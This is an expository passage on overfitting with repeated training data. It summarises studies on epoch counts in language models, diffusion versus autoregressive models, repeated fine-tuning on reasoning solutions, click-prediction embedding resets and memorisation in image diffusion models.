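Larger models reach their best performance after fewer epochs when the amount of training text is fixed. Chai and Xiong found that the best number of epochs barely changes if the text grows in proportion to the model, so the low epoch counts for large models may not apply to a developer who has far more text.

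The epoch counts are also hard to compare because the number of weight updates per epoch can vary widely. Kim and colleagues' smaller models were trained for about 6,000 updates in 8 epochs, while the models in the last two rows were trained for about 9,500 in 50 epochs and 10,000 in 28. Part of the spread may therefore come from batch size.

None of these experiments can test the strict claim, because nobody knows the lowest achievable loss on ordinary text. Kim and colleagues extrapolate that it is roughly 1.9, and estimate that their best method would reach 3.17 on 200 million tokens with unlimited computing power. Most of the gap between those figures could come from having so little text. But the experiments are evidence against the weaker claim that performance doesn't fall as a model fits more of its data. With ordinary settings, performance fell after a few dozen epochs at most.

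### Predicting hidden words instead of the next word

To train a diffusion language model, a program hides a random share of the tokens in a passage, and the model predicts them from the remaining tokens on both sides of each gap. Ordinary language models are called autoregressive because they always predict the next token from the earlier ones.

Prabhudesai and colleagues trained 100 autoregressive and 100 diffusion models, using the same architecture and the usual weight decay of 0.1. On 100 million unique tokens, the best autoregressive model reached a held-out loss of 3.71 after 50 epochs, and longer training made it worse. The best diffusion model reached 3.55 after 500 epochs, with no sign of overfitting by then. Diffusion models did much worse than autoregressive models after a single pass through the data, so they have an advantage only when the data is repeated many times.

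This resistance to overfitting is not benign overfitting, because the model can't simply memorise the answers to a fixed list of tasks. A passage of 2,048 tokens has 2^2048 possible patterns of blanks, so the model practically never gets the same task twice. Prabhudesai and colleagues think that learning to predict tokens in many different orders helps prevent overfitting. When they trained autoregressive models on 16 orderings of each passage, the held-out loss came close to that of diffusion models.

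Gao and colleagues question whether diffusion itself is needed. They trained models with 600 million parameters on 3 billion tokens for 120 epochs and tested them on six sets of language and common-sense questions:

| Training method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Autoregressive, usual settings | 46.8% |
| Diffusion | 48.1% |
| Autoregressive, weight decay of 0.5 | 50.0% |
| Autoregressive, 10% dropout in the feed-forward layers | 51.3% |

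Hiding 30% or 50% of the input tokens also stopped the autoregressive model from overfitting. Prabhudesai and colleagues had also tried hiding tokens but found no benefit. The two groups hid tokens in different ways, and Gao and colleagues had 30 times as much text. Either difference could explain the disagreement. The first comparison used the usual weight decay for both kinds of model, so it probably overstated the advantage of diffusion, given how much stronger regularisation helped autoregressive models.

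The experiment by Gao and colleagues also shows that held-out loss can start to rise long before a model becomes less useful. The held-out loss of their ordinary autoregressive model began to rise after about 10,000 updates (28 epochs), but its scores on the two question sets they tracked began to fall only after about 30,000 updates (84 epochs).

### Fine-tuning on small sets of worked solutions

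After pretraining, developers fine-tune a language model on examples of the behaviour they want. For reasoning models, these are often long step-by-step solutions, which are expensive to produce. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues, 2026) tests whether it is better to train repeatedly on a few solutions or once on each of many.

They fine-tuned three pretrained models. In the main comparison, every run made 51,200 updates, each on a single solution. A model could train on 51,200 solutions once, for example, or on 400 solutions 128 times. The table shows average scores on two mathematics competitions (AIME 2024 and 2025) and a set of graduate-level science questions (GPQA). The third column shows the share of training tokens for which the Olmo model's top prediction was correct.

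| Epochs | Solutions | Training tokens correct, Olmo3-7B | Score, Olmo3-7B | Score, Qwen3-8B | Score, Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 75.7% | 17.2% | 15.0% | 8.4% |
| 4 | 12,800 | 84.1% | 27.6% | 25.4% | 21.8% |
| 8 | 6,400 | 92.2% | 36.5% | 33.4% | 29.1% |
| 16 | 3,200 | 98.0% | 38.5% | 37.6% | 25.7% |
| 32 | 1,600 | 100.0% | 38.8% | 36.2% | 22.9% |
| 128 | 400 | 100.0% | 38.4% | 30.4% | 12.4% |

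After 32 epochs, the Olmo model fitted every training token it was checked on, and its test scores stayed high, even as its loss on held-out solutions rose substantially and it became more confident. As with classifiers, a rising loss need not mean worse answers, because the held-out loss measures how well the model predicts the exact wording of someone else's solution, while the tests check only the final answer.

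The Olmo result is the clearest case of harmless interpolation in a modern language model, though only in the sense that scores didn't fall. Both Qwen models got worse after 8 or 16 epochs, and the smaller one fell to less than half of its best score. Repetition may not be the only reason, because the runs with more epochs also used fewer solutions.

Part of the improvement comes from the model learning to finish its answers within the token limit. Kopiczko and colleagues cut off answers at 30,000 tokens, and after one epoch the Olmo model completed only 24% of them. It scored 11.5% on GPQA, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. After 32 epochs it finished about 89% of its answers. They also suggest that fine-tuning brings out abilities the model already has from pretraining, in which case a few hundred solutions could be enough. They consider the cause of the benefit an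 open problem.

One of their experiments comes closer to a test with wrong labels. They fine-tuned the Olmo model on solutions that ended in right or wrong answers, with 6,400 updates in each run. After 16 epochs on 400 solutions, the model trained on wrong answers scored 40.0% on AIME 2024, 33.3% on AIME 2025 and 29.3% on GPQA, compared with 37.3%, 34.2% and 23.4% for the model trained on right answers.

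These results don't show that a model can fit random errors without harm. A long solution with a wrong answer may contain many correct steps, unlike a flipped label in an image dataset, which contains nothing useful. The wrong solutions also probably came from harder problems, and Kopiczko and colleagues suggest that this difficulty could have helped. Poor examples did seem to do harm in another test, where a much weaker model wrote the solutions. With four times as many updates, the best share of problems that the Olmo model solved in at least one attempt fell from 54.0% to 49.5%.

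### Click prediction and the second epoch

Advertising and recommendation systems predict whether a user will click on an item. In these systems, overfitting can do obvious harm almost as soon as the data repeat. *Towards Understanding the Overfitting Phenomenon of Deep Click-Through Rate Prediction Models* (2022) gives an example from a model in use on Alibaba's advertising platform. The paper measured performance with AUC, the chance that a model ranks a clicked item above one the user ignored, averaged over users. The AUC dropped sharply at the start of the second epoch, and again at the start of later epochs.

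The same drop, which the paper calls the one-epoch phenomenon, appeared in both of its datasets. It persisted over ten epochs and with the simplest network and inputs. Earlier researchers had found that many click models did best after a single epoch on Avazu, another click dataset.

Click-through rate prediction models give each user, item or other category its own list of adjustable numbers, called an embedding. *Multi-Epoch Learning for Deep Click-Through Rate Prediction Models* (2023) hypothesizes that these embeddings overfit because there are very many categories and most appear only rarely.

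Suppose a user appears once in the data and clicks on an advert for shoes. During the first epoch, training adjusts that user's embedding to raise the predicted probability of the click. When the same record comes back in the second epoch, the embedding already contains some information about the click. The rest of the network can learn to rely on this kind of information, which is much less useful for predicting clicks on new adverts.

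The proposed remedy is to reset all the embeddings at the start of each epoch while keeping the rest of the network. This did significantly better than one-epoch training, and the paper also reports benefits in a real-world application at Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform. The result supports the hypothesis, because resetting the embeddings would not help if the harmful memorization were all in the rest of the network. But it isn't conclusive, because the resets also give the network a new version of each input to train on, which can reduce overfitting in other ways.

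The drop probably begins long before the model fits every click, because the model has seen each record only once by then. It is therefore a case of harmful overfitting without interpolation. In language models, by contrast, Chai and Xiong found that a second epoch of text helped almost as much as fresh text, so the safe number of epochs depends on the kind of data.

### When a perfect fit means copying

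A perfect fit to the training data is undesirable in an image generator, which is meant to produce new pictures. An image diffusion model trains on pictures with added random noise and learns to predict the originals. It generates a picture by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time.

The perfect solution to this training task has a simple formula. If the training images are x₁, …, xₙ and the noise has standard deviation σ, the prediction for a noisy picture x that minimises the training loss is a weighted average of the training images. The weight of image xᵢ is proportional to

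exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖² / 2σ²).

Suppose there are two training images, at distances 10 and 11 from the noisy picture. When σ is 10, the nearer image gets 53% of the weight, so the prediction is a blend of the two. When σ is 1, the nearer image gets about 36,000 times the weight of the other. As the generator removes the noise and σ falls, the weighted average turns into a single training image, and the finished picture is a copy of it.

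Benign overfitting has no direct counterpart in diffusion models. The training loss of an interpolating classifier does not constrain its predictions between training points. A diffusion model, however, is trained on images with random noise added, and that noise can move an image anywhere in the space of images, so the training loss determines the best output everywhere.

Image generators produce new pictures because they don't reach this solution. *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (2025) identifies two points in training, one when the model begins to generate good pictures and a later one when it begins to reproduce its training images. The share of copies grows after the second point. Stopping between the two gives good pictures without copying.

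The two points appear when the training set is small enough for the model to memorise. With enough images for a given number of parameters, the architecture prevents memorisation. In between is a wide range of dataset sizes where the model could copy its training images but early stopping prevents it. In that range, good results support stopping training before the model fits its data, as with noisy labels in classification.

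### What training reports leave out

Most of the evidence above comes from controlled experiments on models much smaller than the leading commercial ones. Published training recipes are less informative. Kopiczko and colleagues list the number of fine-tuning epochs in several of them: two for Olmo 3, two to three for DeepSeek-R1, 15 for a small reasoning project called LIMO, and "multiple epochs" for Llama 3. The developers generally reported these numbers without testing alternatives, so the recipes don't show whether more or fewer epochs would have worked better. The epoch counts also don't show whether the models fitted all their examples.

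An average number of epochs can also hide heavy repetition. In an experiment by Hernandez and colleagues, repeated data reduced a model's performance to that of a model half its size, but the average token appeared only 1.1 times because 90% of the training tokens were unique. A developer could accurately report about one epoch for such a model.

To judge whether a deployed language model overfits, an outsider would need to know how often each source was repeated in training, how well the model fits the repeated text, and how its held-out performance changed during training. For an image generator, the most direct test is to compare its pictures with the training set, which requires access to it. If a developer keeps these details private, outsiders cannot tell from high benchmark scores alone whether the model never interpolated, interpolated harmlessly, or would have been better with less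 training.
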